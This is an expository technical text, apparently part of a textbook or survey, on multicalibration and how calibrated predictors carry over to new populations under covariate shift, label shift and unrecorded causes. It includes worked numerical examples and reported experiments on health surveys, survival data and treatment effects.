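Even the average prediction can be wrong if the class doesn't describe the shift. Suppose the low scorers in A make up 40% of a target, and each of the other three combinations of group and score makes up 20%. The average prediction is 0.46, but the true average is 0.44. The density ratio is 1.6 for A's low scorers and 0.8 for everyone else, so no function of group membership alone can match it. The misfit is 0.2, so the theorem bounds the error by 0.2. Because each prediction is off by only 0.1, the bound can be tightened to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is the actual error.

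Since α limits an average over the whole source, it has to be much smaller if the target might consist mostly of a rare group. If a group makes up 1% of the source but all of the target, a predictor could pass a test with α = 0.001 and still miss the target average by 0.1. In their 2026 paper on boosting, Ye and Li show more generally that if the target's density ratio is proportional to a group function h in the class, the error is at most α divided by the average of h over the source. For a yes-or-no group, that average is the group's share of the source. Their version of the theorem also covers a source that pools several domains, weighting each domain's misfit by its share of the data.

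The same proof works for statistics other than the mean. *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) uses a generalised form of multicalibration to extend the idea to individual predictions and to measures of uncertainty in unseen targets. For example, a model might estimate the 90th percentile of each patient's hospital costs. The analyst replaces the error y − f(x) with the gap between 0.9 and an indicator that is 1 if the patient's costs fall below the estimate. If the gap averages roughly zero when weighted by any density ratio in the class, about 90% of patients in each corresponding target will have costs below their estimates.

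### Death rates in two health surveys

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American surveys from the early 1990s, both linked to death records. The source was NHANES, with 20,050 adults, and the target was NHIS, with 19,738. They estimated the share of NHIS respondents who died within 15 years, using features such as age, sex, ethnicity, income, smoking and self-reported health. The 15-year death rate was 27.67% in NHANES and 17.57% in NHIS. The gap is partly due to age, since people over 75 made up 13.7% of the NHANES sample and 6.8% of the NHIS population.

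The researchers trained a random forest on NHANES and corrected it with MCBoost, an audit-and-correct algorithm. The auditor was ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small. They also tried a hybrid method, which trains a random forest on NHANES cases weighted to resemble NHIS. The hybrid needs target data before training, so it loses the main practical advantage of a single predictor.

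They then treated each demographic subgroup of NHIS as a separate target. The table gives the errors, in percentage points, for the whole population and some of the subgroups. A positive number is an overestimate.

| Target | True rate (%) | Source mean | Reweighting | Hybrid | Random forest | Corrected forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 17.57 | 10.10 | 2.37 | 0.35 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
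| Women | 16.48 | 8.63 | 2.40 | 1.89 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Age 18–24 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 5.18 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Age 25–44 | 3.86 | 1.84 | −0.20 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Age 70–74 | 60.03 | 4.21 | −1.36 | −4.07 | −3.02 | 0.61 |
| Age 75+ | 86.25 | 4.22 | 3.53 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| Black | 18.94 | 4.14 | −4.00 | −1.30 | −0.66 | −0.52 |
| Other ethnicity | 8.96 | 6.66 | −0.02 | 2.44 | 3.52 | −2.06 |

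For the population as a whole, the correction halved the random forest's error and was clearly more accurate than reweighting. The hybrid's estimate was even closer to the true rate, but the difference is too small to show which method is better. The true rate is itself estimated from about 20,000 respondents, so it has a standard error of around 0.3 percentage points from sampling alone.

The subgroups are a harder test. The corrected forest had a smaller error than the uncorrected one in 11 of the 12 subgroups that Kim and colleagues report, but for people over 75 the correction raised the error from 0.51 to 2.19. The corrected forest beat reweighting with a single propensity score in nine subgroups, but it beat reweighting with a separate propensity score for each subgroup in only seven.

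Its worst result in relative terms was for ages 18 to 24, where it overestimated the true rate of 2.23% by 1.76 points, or 79%. The uncorrected forest's error for this group was 6.03 points, while reweighting got the rate almost exactly right. Reweighting also did far better in the "other" category, where the auditor had little data because NHANES contained only about 310 such people.

The overall error of 0.52 is the average of errors in the six age groups, which range from −1.99 to 2.19 and partly cancel. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the shifts in the chosen class. A target with a very different age structure could have a larger error.

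### Choosing the class

Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they controlled the form of the true density ratio, which was unknown in the mortality study. They started with 31,319 Pew Research Center interviews of people who had opted in to online surveys, and a reference sample of 20,000 people from higher-quality surveys. The outcome was whether a person had voted in the 2014 midterm election, and the features were age, sex, education, ethnicity and census division.

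The researchers fitted a propensity score between the two samples and used it to draw artificial targets from the online interviews. To make a shift stronger, they raised the odds to a power q. With q = 3, a kind of respondent that had been twice as common in the target became eight times as common. They used three propensity models: a logistic regression, a logistic regression with interactions between pairs of features, and a decision tree.

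The error of the plain source mean grew steadily with q. Reweighting was almost unbiased even under extreme shifts, but its estimates varied a lot from one run to the next. Capping the weights made the estimates steadier but more biased. The random forest corrected with ridge regression had a low error, competitive with that of reweighting, and its estimates varied less.

The researchers also corrected a random forest using decision trees as the auditor. This version did well when a tree had generated the shift, but had considerable errors under both logistic shifts. The theorem suggests why. A logistic propensity score gives a density ratio of the form exp(−z), where z is a weighted sum of the features. This ratio varies smoothly with each feature and is very large for a few kinds of case. A small tree divides the population into a few boxes and gives each box one value, so it can miss those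 extremes.

*Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability* (Ye and Li, 2024) repeats Kim and colleagues' justification for ridge regression, that 1 − z approximates exp(−z). The approximation is accurate for mild shifts and poor for strong ones. At z = −0.2 the two values are 1.20 and 1.22, but at z = −2 they are 3 and 7.39. Ridge regression probably did well under strong shifts because a linear auditor is good at finding the errors that matter most. A logistic shift moves the population steadily in one direction, say towards older and more educated people, and the errors that matter most are those that rise or fall in that direction.

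In Ye and Li's 2026 simulations, by contrast, tree auditors reduced both bias and squared error much more than linear auditors did. Ye and Li tested the corrected predictors on oddly shaped subgroups and nonlinear shifts that they hadn't specified to the algorithm in advance. The outcome also depended on the features through a sine, a square and a product, so a linear auditor would have missed many of the starting model's errors.

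Ye and Li recommend matching the auditor to the expected shift if the analyst knows something about it, and otherwise suggest trees as a safer default. The first recommendation follows from the theorem, but the second is harder to accept after the Pew experiment, in which trees would have failed two of the three tests. An analyst who is unsure could audit with both kinds of function, because a predictor that is multiaccurate for two classes has the guarantee for each of them, but this requires a longer search and more data.

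In theory, even small trees should eventually handle a smooth shift. Ye and Li proved that if boosting continues to its limit, the guarantee extends from the auditor's own functions to sums of them, and a sum of many small trees can closely approximate a smooth curve. In practice the algorithm stops early, and the permitted error for each function then grows with the function's root mean square over the source, so the guarantee weakens most for extreme shifts. For example, if a group grows from 1% of the source to 80% of the target, the root mean square of the density ratio is about 8, so the permitted error is eight times what it would be with no shift.

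### Survival data

Medical studies often end before every patient's outcome is known. Some patients move away, and others are still alive when the study closes. Statisticians call these patients censored. An analyst estimating the share of patients who survive five years can't use the audit-and-correct algorithm directly, because the outcome y is missing for anyone who left after two years.

Ye and Li's 2024 paper fills the gap with pseudo-observations. These come from the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which looks at each moment when someone dies, works out the fraction of patients still under observation who survived it, and multiplies the fractions together. The pseudo-observation for patient i is

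$$N \times (\text{estimate from all } N \text{ patients}) - (N-1) \times (\text{estimate without patient } i).$$

If nobody is censored, the pseudo-observation is 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who doesn't. Suppose there are four patients. The first dies in year 1, the second leaves the study in year 2, the third dies in year 3, and the fourth is still alive in year 4. The estimated chance of surviving past year 3 is 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375. Without the second patient it would be 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so the second patient's pseudo-observation is 4 × 0.375 − 3 × 1/3 = 0.5. The first, third and fourth patients get 0, −0.5 and 1.5. The four values average 0.375, the same as the estimated chance of survival, though they look strange as individual outcomes. Ye and Li found that forcing them into the range from 0 to 1 made predictions worse.

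The algorithm then treats the pseudo-observations as outcomes, and a version of the theorem still holds. This version requires more data than usual because the pseudo-observations are noisy. It also requires an assumption about censoring. In the simplest case, the assumption is that the time at which a patient leaves the study is unrelated to the patient's features and to how long the patient would have survived.

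Ye and Li tested the method on two American studies of heart disease. The source was 1,514 patients with chronic kidney disease from CRIC, and the target was the 383 participants in MESA, a general-population study, who also had kidney disease. The two groups still differed a lot, with more diabetes and high blood pressure in CRIC. Ye and Li estimated the share of these MESA participants free of heart disease after one to five years, and the corrected models were more accurate than the uncorrected models or reweighting. However, heart disease was rare in both samples and the target was small, so the comparison is based on few events.

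Their simulations gave similar results. With 1,000 cases and a mild shift, reweighting and the corrected models did about equally well. With a strong shift, reweighting failed and the corrected models were the most accurate. The propensity model had the right form in these simulations, so reweighting probably failed because a few cases with very large weights dominated the estimates.

### Treatment effects

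Doctors and policymakers often want to know how much difference a treatment would make, which is harder to learn than the average outcome because nobody is both treated and untreated. *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts* (Kern, Kim and Zhou, 2024) adapts the method to estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the average effect among people with given features.

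The simplest version starts with two predictors, one for the outcomes of treated patients and one for those of untreated patients, and estimates the effect as the difference between them. MCBoost corrects each predictor on separate data from its own treatment group. If the treated patients were mostly young and the target population is old, the density ratio for the first predictor has to account for that difference, and the ratio for the second has to account for any difference between the untreated patients and the target population. When the class contains both ratios, each predictor's average error in the target is at most α, so the error in the average effect is at most 2α. To estimate the effect accurately within subgroups of the target as well, the class must contain the products of the ratios and the subgroup functions.

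This assumes that the recorded features account for any differences between treated and untreated patients that also affect the outcome. Randomisation ensures this in a trial, but the assumption may fail in an observational study. Observational studies often have far more patients, however, so Kern and colleagues also tried training the predictors on observational data and correcting them with data from a small trial.

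Kern and colleagues applied this method to the Women's Health Initiative, which had run both a trial and an observational study of hormone replacement therapy. Researchers had suspected that unrecorded differences between women who took hormones and women who didn't were distorting the observational results. Kern and colleagues estimated the therapy's effect on blood pressure, using only age and ethnicity as features. Correcting the predictors on trial data reduced the bias in the estimated average effect, even when the trial sample was small. A model trained on the trial alone also had little bias, but with small samples its estimates for particular kinds of women were much less accurate. The true effects for those women are unknown, so Kern and colleagues measured accuracy against estimates from another part of the trial.

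In simulations where the target population differed from the source, the correction consistently improved the two-predictor method under moderate and strong shifts. With small training sets, it also beat causal forests, a leading method designed for treatment effects. The benefit was smaller with more training data, because a flexible model that has learned the true effects stays accurate under covariate shift. *Universal Adaptability*, a 2023 set of slides by Kern and Kreuter, describes the approach as "robust, but not efficient". The correction protects against bias in unfamiliar populations, but specialised methods make more use of the problem's structure and can be more precise when the population stays the same.

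## When calibration itself carries over to a new population

Someone using a predictor in a new population might want more than an accurate average. The table lists four properties the predictor could have there and what each requires on the source. All rows assume covariate shift and overlap, and w is the target's density ratio.

| Property on the target | Requirement on the source |
| --- | --- |
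| The average prediction is right | Multiaccuracy for a class that contains w |
| The predictor is calibrated | Multicalibration for a class that contains w |
| The predictor is multicalibrated for a list of groups | Multicalibration for a class that contains w times each group function |
| The squared error is near the lowest possible | Predictions close to the true probabilities wherever the target has cases |

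Each property implies the ones above it, as long as the list of groups includes the whole population.

### The bias at a single score

Weighting by w turns a source average into a target average, and this also works within any set of cases that the features define. The cases with score v are such a set. Roth, in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook, proves the rule for any function F of the features and the outcome:

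$$\Pr_S[f=v]\;E_S[\,wF \mid f=v\,] = \Pr_T[f=v]\;E_T[\,F \mid f=v\,].$$

Apply the rule once with F = y − v and once with F = 1, then divide the first equation by the second:

$$E_T[\,y \mid f=v\,] - v \;=\; \frac{E_S[\,w\,(y-v) \mid f=v\,]}{E_S[\,w \mid f=v\,]}.$$

The left side is the predictor's bias at score v in the target. Multicalibration with w as the group function keeps the numerator on the right small. The denominator is the frequency of score v in the target divided by its frequency in the source.

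The earlier two-score predictor is multiaccurate for groups A and B but off by 0.1 at each score within each group. In a target made up only of A, w is 2 for A and 0 for B. Low scorers in the source are split equally between the groups, so the numerator at 0.3 is 0.5 × 2 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0 × 0.1 = −0.1, and the denominator is 1. In the target, the risk is therefore 0.2 at a score of 0.3 and, by the same calculation, 0.8 at a score of 0.7. The average prediction and average outcome are both still 0.5.

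Adding up the size of the bias over all scores gives the target's ECE:

$$\sum_v \Pr_T[f=v]\,\big|E_T[y \mid f=v]-v\big| \;=\; \sum_v \Pr_S[f=v]\,\big|E_S[w(y-v)\mid f=v]\big|.$$

The right side is the predictor's multicalibration error for w on the source. If the predictor is multicalibrated to within α for a class that contains w, its ECE in the target is at most α. If the class doesn't contain w, Roth shows that the ECE is at most α plus the misfit between w and the class. The theorem on averages has the same bound. The only added requirement for the stronger conclusion is more source data, since multicalibration takes more data than multiaccuracy.

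Because multicalibration applies at each score separately, it also protects against some shifts whose density ratio w isn't in the class. Suppose w is a weighted sum of group functions at every score, with weights that can differ from score to score. The numerator is then a weighted sum of terms that are all zero for an exactly multicalibrated predictor.

In the simplest case, w depends only on the score, and ordinary calibration is enough. For example, a specialist clinic might admit most patients with high scores and few with low scores. If it selects only by score, a score of 0.7 still means a risk of 0.7 there. If it also prefers younger patients, the predictor needs to be multicalibrated for age.

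### Judging decisions without new outcomes

Calibration in the target population lets a hospital evaluate a decision rule before it has any outcomes of its own. The hospital runs the predictor on its patients and computes the rule's expected loss as if a patient with score v had the disease with probability v. Roth shows that, for any rule based on the score, this estimate is off by at most C times the target's ECE. Each action has one loss when the patient has the disease and another when the patient doesn't, and C is the largest sum of the two for any action. If the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, C is 1.

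Suppose a hospital diagnoses everyone with a score above 0.5. The two-score predictor's scores imply that 30% of the diagnoses will be wrong, which is true in the source. In a target made up only of A, 20% are wrong, and in one made up only of B, 40% are. Both error rates differ from the estimate by 0.1, the most that the bound allows for an ECE of 0.1. If the hospital checked only the average prediction, it would not detect a problem in either target.

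Calibration also helps with choosing a diagnostic rule. Diagnosing everyone whose score is at least 0.5 gives an error rate at most 2α higher than that of the best possible rule based on the score, where α is the score's ECE on the target population.

### Keeping multicalibration

A predictor can stay calibrated in the target population as a whole and still lose calibration within groups. In this example, the predictor assigns 0.5 to everyone, and older people are more common in the target.

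| | True rate | Prediction | Share of source | Share of target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger women | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Older women | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Younger men | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Older men | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

In the source, the predictor is multicalibrated for women, men, younger people and older people, because the rate in each group is 0.5. The density ratio is 0.4 for younger people and 1.6 for older people. This ratio is a weighted sum of two of the group functions, so the predictor stays calibrated overall in the target. But it is no longer calibrated for women, whose rate there is 0.44, or for men, whose rate is 0.56.

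To find the bias among women in the target, an analyst would weight the source by w and keep only the women. This is the same as weighting the source by the product of w and the group function for women, which takes different values for older and younger women. No weighted sum of the four original group functions equals this product.

Ye and Li (2026) formalize this as a transfer theorem. If a predictor is multicalibrated on the source for every product of a density ratio and a group function, it is multicalibrated on the target for the group functions. The permitted error grows by a multiple of the root-mean-square distance between w and the nearest density ratio in the class.

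Some results need a single class that works for the source and every target in a family. Such a class must be closed under multiplication by the family's density ratios, meaning that multiplying any function in the class by any of these ratios gives a function that is also in the class. If the class contains the constant 1, it must then contain w, w², w³ and so on for every density ratio w in the family.

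This strong condition holds if the function class contains every function that is constant within fixed cells of the population, such as combinations of sex and age band, and the density ratios are constant within those cells too. It generally fails for linear functions, since the product of two linear functions has squared terms. It also fails for trees of limited depth, because the product of two trees, each with two levels of splits, can need four levels.

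Multiplying by w also makes functions larger, which weakens the guarantee. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that multiplying a group function by 10 multiplies its error by 10, so a limit on the error means little without a limit on the size of the functions. If a predictor's error is at most α for all functions in the class with values between −1 and 1, and the density ratio w reaches 10, the error on the target could be as large as 10α for functions of the same size.

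### Getting close to the lowest possible error

A multicalibrated predictor can still be uninformative, such as one that predicts the base rate for everyone. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a multicalibrated predictor is guaranteed to have nearly the lowest possible squared error on every target distribution in a family.

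The class must be closed under multiplication by the family's density ratios. On every target in the family, it must also satisfy a weak-learning condition, which adds a margin γ to the richness condition from Globus-Harris and colleagues. In any part of the target that isn't tiny, if the true probabilities beat the best constant prediction by more than γ in squared error, some function in the class must also beat it by more than γ.

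To see why this helps, suppose a predictor's squared error on the target is much higher than that of the true probabilities. It must then be much higher among the cases with some score. The predictor gives all these cases the same prediction, so by the weak-learning condition, some function in the class does better on them than a constant. Multicalibration rules out such a function.

The theorem states that the squared error on the target is at most 3γ above the lowest possible if the multicalibration error on the source, on the squared scale, is at most

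$$\frac{\gamma^6}{256\,m^2},$$

where m is the number of different scores. The sixth power comes from changing scales. The argument needs an error of γ³/(16m) on the target, and the proof has to take a square root to carry the error over from the source.

With γ = 0.01 and ten scores, the permitted error is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, or 6 × 10⁻⁹ on the absolute scale. Measuring even one average this precisely would require more than 10¹⁶ cases. A larger γ doesn't make the requirement practical. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25, so the bound is useful only if 3γ is below 0.25. With γ = 0.08, just under this limit, measuring one average would still require about 100 billion cases.

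Even this permitted error is too large, because the proof doesn't account for the size of the density ratio. It applies the permitted error for functions between −1 and 1 to their products with w, which can be much larger. Suppose 0.006% of the source always has the outcome, nobody else does, and the predictor gives everyone a score of 0. Let the class contain every function, so that it satisfies both conditions. The multicalibration error is at most 0.00006² = 3.6 × 10⁻⁹, within the 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ that the theorem permits for γ = 0.1 and one score. If the target consists only of the rare group, the squared error should be at most 0.3 under the theorem, but it is actually 1. Dividing the permitted error by the square of the largest density ratio repairs the proof and makes the requirement even stricter.

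There is a simpler way to bound the error on the target. As before, p\*(x) is the true probability. The amount by which a predictor's squared error exceeds the lowest possible is the average of (f − p\*)², and

$$E_T\big[(f-p^*)^2\big] = E_S\big[w\,(f-p^*)^2\big] \le \max(w)\; E_S\big[(f-p^*)^2\big].$$

If no kind of case is more than ten times as common in the target as in the source, a predictor within 0.003 of the lowest possible error on the source is within 0.03 of the lowest possible error on the target. The class doesn't have to be closed under any operation. Getting that close on the source is difficult, and so is confirming it, since nobody can observe p\*. Globus-Harris and colleagues proved that LSBoost gets within 2γ of the lowest possible error on the source in at most 2/γ² rounds if the class satisfies the weak-learning condition on the source. For a gap of 0.003, that is about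 890,000 rounds in the worst case, assuming unlimited data.

In *HappyMap*, Deng, Dwork and Zhang take a more direct route. Because p\* is the average outcome given x, replacing one of the two factors f − p\* with f − y leaves the average unchanged:

$$E_T\big[(f-p^*)^2\big] = E_T\big[(f-p^*)(f-y)\big] = E_S\big[w\,(f-p^*)(f-y)\big].$$

The last expression has the form of a multicalibration test, with w(f − p\*) as the group function. The analyst knows neither w nor p\*, but can choose a class of density ratios w and a class of candidate predictors p. The audit-and-correct algorithm then runs on every combination w(f − p). If the classes contain the true w and p\*, the squared error on the target is at most α above the lowest possible. A permitted error of 0.03 then gives the same guarantee that Wu and colleagues get only with a permitted error of 6 × 10⁻⁹ or less.

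However, some candidate must be close to the true probability over the whole source. The weak-learning condition requires only functions that improve slightly on a constant, and the function can differ across parts of the population. When the classes contain only approximations to w and p\*, the bound grows by a term that depends on the fourth powers of the approximation errors, so the bound is sensitive to rare but large errors in the density ratio.

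### Quantiles and prediction intervals

The same algebra works for quantiles, such as an upper limit that each patient's hospital costs should stay below 90% of the time. The gap between 0.9 and an indicator, which is 1 if costs are within the limit and 0 otherwise, replaces y − v. Roth's rule holds for any function of the features and the outcome, so the average gap among target patients with a given limit is again a w-weighted average over the source.

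Deng and colleagues prove in *HappyMap* that, with a permitted error of α on the source, the share of target patients whose costs stay within their limits differs from 90% by at most α + β, where β is the root-mean-square distance between w and the closest ratio in the class. Outcomes must be continuous and not too concentrated around any one value, because otherwise a tiny correction to a limit could greatly change how many patients exceed it. An earlier method adapts conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to decide how wide intervals should be, but it requires the exact density ratio.

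To get a two-sided interval, an analyst can run the algorithm twice, once for the 5th percentile and once for the 95th. The permitted errors of the two runs add up to 2α. Alternatively, the analyst can take an existing prediction h(x), treat the distance |y − h(x)| as the outcome, and find an upper limit for it. The interval then extends that far on either side of h(x).

Ye and Li's bound for averages also holds for coverage errors. The bound is α divided by the source average of h, a group function proportional to the density ratio. If α is 0.002 and the target consists entirely of a group that makes up 2% of the source, the error could reach 0.1, so a limit meant to hold for 90% of patients might hold for only 80%. The bound is much smaller for a gradual shift. With the same α, if the density ratio is proportional to age, scaled from 0 to 1 with a source average of 0.5, the error is at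 most 0.004.

Correct coverage is a weak guarantee by itself. A computer could choose 90% of patients at random, set their limits to infinity, and set everyone else's limit below zero. These limits would hold for 90% of patients in every group and every target, and would be useless. *HappyMap* describes two safeguards:

- **Check coverage at each limit.** This stronger property, called multivalidity, is to coverage what multicalibration is to multiaccuracy. The random limits fail because an infinite limit always holds and a negative one never does. The drawback is that multivalid intervals can be much longer.
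- **Start from a good model.** If the original limits are close to the true quantiles in the source, the corrected ones stay close, under some technical conditions. Their mean squared distance from the true quantiles is at most a constant times a bound on the original distance.

Deng and colleagues also suggest that adding subgroups to the class of density ratios would give correct coverage within each subgroup of the target. The example with older women suggests this isn't enough, because errors can cancel for each density ratio and each subgroup but not for their products. Ye and Li's transfer theorem, which also applies to quantiles, includes the products.

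None of these methods uses outcomes from the target, so they all depend on an assumption about how the target relates to the source. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that such an assumption is unavoidable for prediction sets, which generalise intervals. Without target outcomes, no procedure can give a useful coverage guarantee that holds for every possible relation between features and outcomes. If any relation is possible, the target outcomes could change completely without changing anything the procedure observes.

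## What the target must share with the source

A multicalibrated predictor stays calibrated in a new population under four conditions: the outcome rate given the features is stable, overlap holds, the density ratio w is in or near the class that the analyst audited, and there is enough source data to make the permitted error α small where calibration in the target requires it. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

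### A group absent from the source

Suppose a hospital builds a risk model on adults, and a second hospital, where 30% of the patients are children, adopts it. The source data contain no information about the children's outcome rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the model gives children an average score of 0.2, its error on children alone could make its average prediction for the second hospital as much as 0.06 too high or 0.24 too low.

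Auditing a model on source data that includes only adults can't show whether its predictions for children are accurate. If two models agree about every adult, but one gives all children a score of 0.05 and the other 0.6, every audit on the source gives the same result for both. The prediction for a child then depends on how the model's formula extrapolates, and corrections from the audit extrapolate too. If a linear correction raises scores by 0.02 for each decade of age above 50, it also lowers a five-year-old's score by 0.09, with no evidence about five-year-olds.

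Some methods for adapting models to new populations train a neural network to describe cases in a way that hides whether they came from the source or the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that making the two populations look alike can't create labels where the source has none. If the source has no labels for children, the network might learn to describe them as if they were small adults, but their risks could still differ.

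### A rare group

Even with overlap, the predictor can fail on the target if the group is rare in the source. If a group makes up 1% of the source and all of the target, its weight w is 100, so an α of 0.01 allows an error of 1 on the target, the largest possible. The predictor could give everyone in the group a score of 0 when all of them have the outcome, and still pass the audit.

A smaller α would fix this but requires more data. Estimating an outcome rate to within about 0.05 takes around 400 cases. Because this group makes up 1% of the source, getting 400 of its members takes 40,000 source cases. Checking ten equally common scores separately within the group would take 400,000. If the target had the same mix as the source, 4,000 source cases would be enough to check all ten scores.

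Without some limit on the possible shifts, the total sample size needed can grow without bound. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that this happens as the number of possible cases grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. A rough calculation suggests why. If there are a million equally common kinds of patient, a thousand source records and a thousand target records will have about one matching pair between them. Multicalibration avoids this growth by assuming that the density ratio belongs to a fairly simple class.

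### A shift outside the class

An analyst who wants to serve unseen populations has to choose that class without seeing them. As *HappyMap* notes, nobody can estimate w without a sample from the target. The choice can go wrong even when the two populations look alike. Here is the earlier example of a predictor that gives everyone 0.5, with a different target:

| | True rate | Prediction | Share of source | Share of target |
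| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger women | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Older women | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Younger men | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Older men | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

As before, the predictor is multicalibrated on the source for each sex and each age group. Each group makes up half of both the source and the target, so a hospital that compared age and sex separately would find no shift. Yet the outcome rate in the target is 0.56. The density ratio is 1.6 for younger women and older men and 0.4 for everyone else, and no weighted sum of the four group functions is closer to it than the constant 1. The misfit is therefore 0.6. Each prediction is off by 0.1, so the error can be at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and it equals 0.06 here.

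A table of age by sex would have exposed the problem, but 20 yes-or-no features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and the relevant difference could be in any of them. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) notes that testing whether two distributions are close can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. In practice, a hospital can therefore rule out only the specific shifts it thinks to test for.

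### When the base rate changes

No amount of unlabelled data, however, can establish that the outcome rate is stable. Suppose half the patients in the source have a disease, and a finding on a scan appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. The predictor gives 0.8 to patients with the finding and 0.2 to the rest, which are exactly the disease rates in those two groups.

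Pure label shift has cut the disease rate in the target to 10%. The odds of disease for a patient with the finding fall from 4:1 to 4:9, by the same factor as the overall odds, so the right score is now 4/13, or about 0.31.

No audit on the source could have revealed this, because the predictor equals the true probability there and passes for every function of the features with α = 0. Unlabelled target data don't settle the matter either. The last column of the table shows a covariate shift that produces exactly the same scans:

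| | Source | Target, label shift | Target, covariate shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the finding | 50% | 26% | 26% |
| Risk with the finding | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Risk without the finding | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Overall disease rate | 50% | 10% | 35.6% |
| Average prediction | 0.50 | 0.356 | 0.356 |

The predictor is perfect in one target and overestimates the disease rate by 25.6 percentage points in the other. Overlap holds in both targets, and if the class includes functions of the finding, the premise about the class also holds in both.

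An analyst who knew that this was label shift could fix the predictor without any new outcomes. If π is the disease rate in the target, the share of patients with the finding is 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π). Setting this equal to 0.26 gives π = 0.1, which determines the new odds. But the analyst could not learn from the scans alone that this was label shift.

In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) simulated what happens when an analyst makes the wrong assumption about what the target shares with the source. The task was to estimate the proportion of positive cases in a target dataset from a classifier's scores. One method assumes that a given score means the same risk in the target as in the source. The other assumes label shift and finds the mixture of positive and negative cases that best reproduces the observed scores.

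| What really stayed fixed | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming fixed risk at each score | Estimate assuming label shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Risk at each score | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Risk at each score | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Even the weak classifier gave good estimates under the right assumption. Under the wrong one, its estimates were off by 36 and 65 percentage points, compared with 7 and 3 for the strong classifier. The base rate matters less when a classifier's scores are strong, so accuracy gives some protection that calibration alone doesn't.

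Wu and Resnick suggest choosing the assumption by asking whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. A buyer's opinion of a product causes the words in the review, which favours label shift. The words in a review cause other readers to find it helpful or not, which favours covariate shift. This test is hard to apply to medical records, because they often contain both causes of a disease, such as smoking, and effects of it, such as a cough.

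### An unrecorded cause

As with the two groups of patients at the clinic, a change in the mix of patients becomes concept shift if the records leave out the feature that changed. Suppose smoking raises a patient's disease risk from 0.1 to 0.5 in every hospital. At every age, 20% of patients smoke in the source and 60% in the target. If the records include only age, the risk at each age rises from 0.18 in the source to 0.34 in the target.

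In general, write u for the unrecorded cause. If the risk given both x and u is the same in the two populations, then

$$E_T[y\mid x] - E_S[y\mid x] = \sum_u \big(P_T(u\mid x) - P_S(u\mid x)\big)\,E[y\mid x,u].$$

For smoking, this is the change in the share of smokers times the extra risk, or 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

This failure is harder to notice than the one with the scans, where the share of patients with the finding changed. If the two hospitals have the same mix of ages, their unlabelled records look identical and the density ratio for the recorded features is 1 for everyone. An analyst can still use the formula and outside knowledge to estimate how large the error could be. If the share of smokers at any age probably differs between the hospitals by no more than 10 percentage points, the error from this source is at most about 0.04.

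More thorough auditing can't make up for a missing feature. When Ye and Li hid group membership from the auditor in their simulations, the corrections hardly reduced the bias within groups. Even flexible tree auditors failed, because they can divide the population only by the features they have.

### What a hospital can check in advance

The four premises need different evidence:

| Premise | Evidence that can test it | What the test can miss |
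| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap | Unlabelled target cases | Missing combinations of many features |
| Density ratio near the class | Unlabelled target cases | Differences in combinations that nobody compares |
| Enough data | Source cases, with unlabelled target cases to estimate the weights | Target groups too rare to appear in the sample |
| Stable outcome rate | Target cases with outcomes | Changes too small for the number of outcomes |

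A large change in the outcome rate takes few labels to detect. Among 20 target patients with the finding on their scans, the predictor implies that about 16 have the disease, but after the label shift only about 6 do. Detecting an error of 0.05 would take several hundred patients with that score.

Outcomes may arrive too late, as with the equations for ten-year heart risk. A research team that publishes a predictor for populations it hasn't sampled can't check any premise that involves the target. It can only look at past experience, for instance by comparing outcome rates for patients with the same features across several source hospitals.

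### The impossibility results

Could a cleverer algorithm make up for the missing labels? Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that in general it can't. They studied yes-or-no classifiers. The learner gets labelled cases from the source and unlabelled cases from the target, and has to classify the target cases. They considered three assumptions:

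- **Similar features.** The source and target distributions are hard to tell apart using classifiers from the chosen class.
- **A good shared classifier.** Some single classifier in the class has a low error on both populations. The usual measure is λ, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any classifier in the class achieves.
- **Covariate shift.** This is the premise of a stable outcome rate.

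Earlier work had shown that similar features and a good shared classifier are together enough, even for a learner that simply fits the source. Ben-David and colleagues showed that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition. If one is missing, for every learner and every sample size there is a target on which, with probability at least 1/2, the learner misclassifies at least half the cases.

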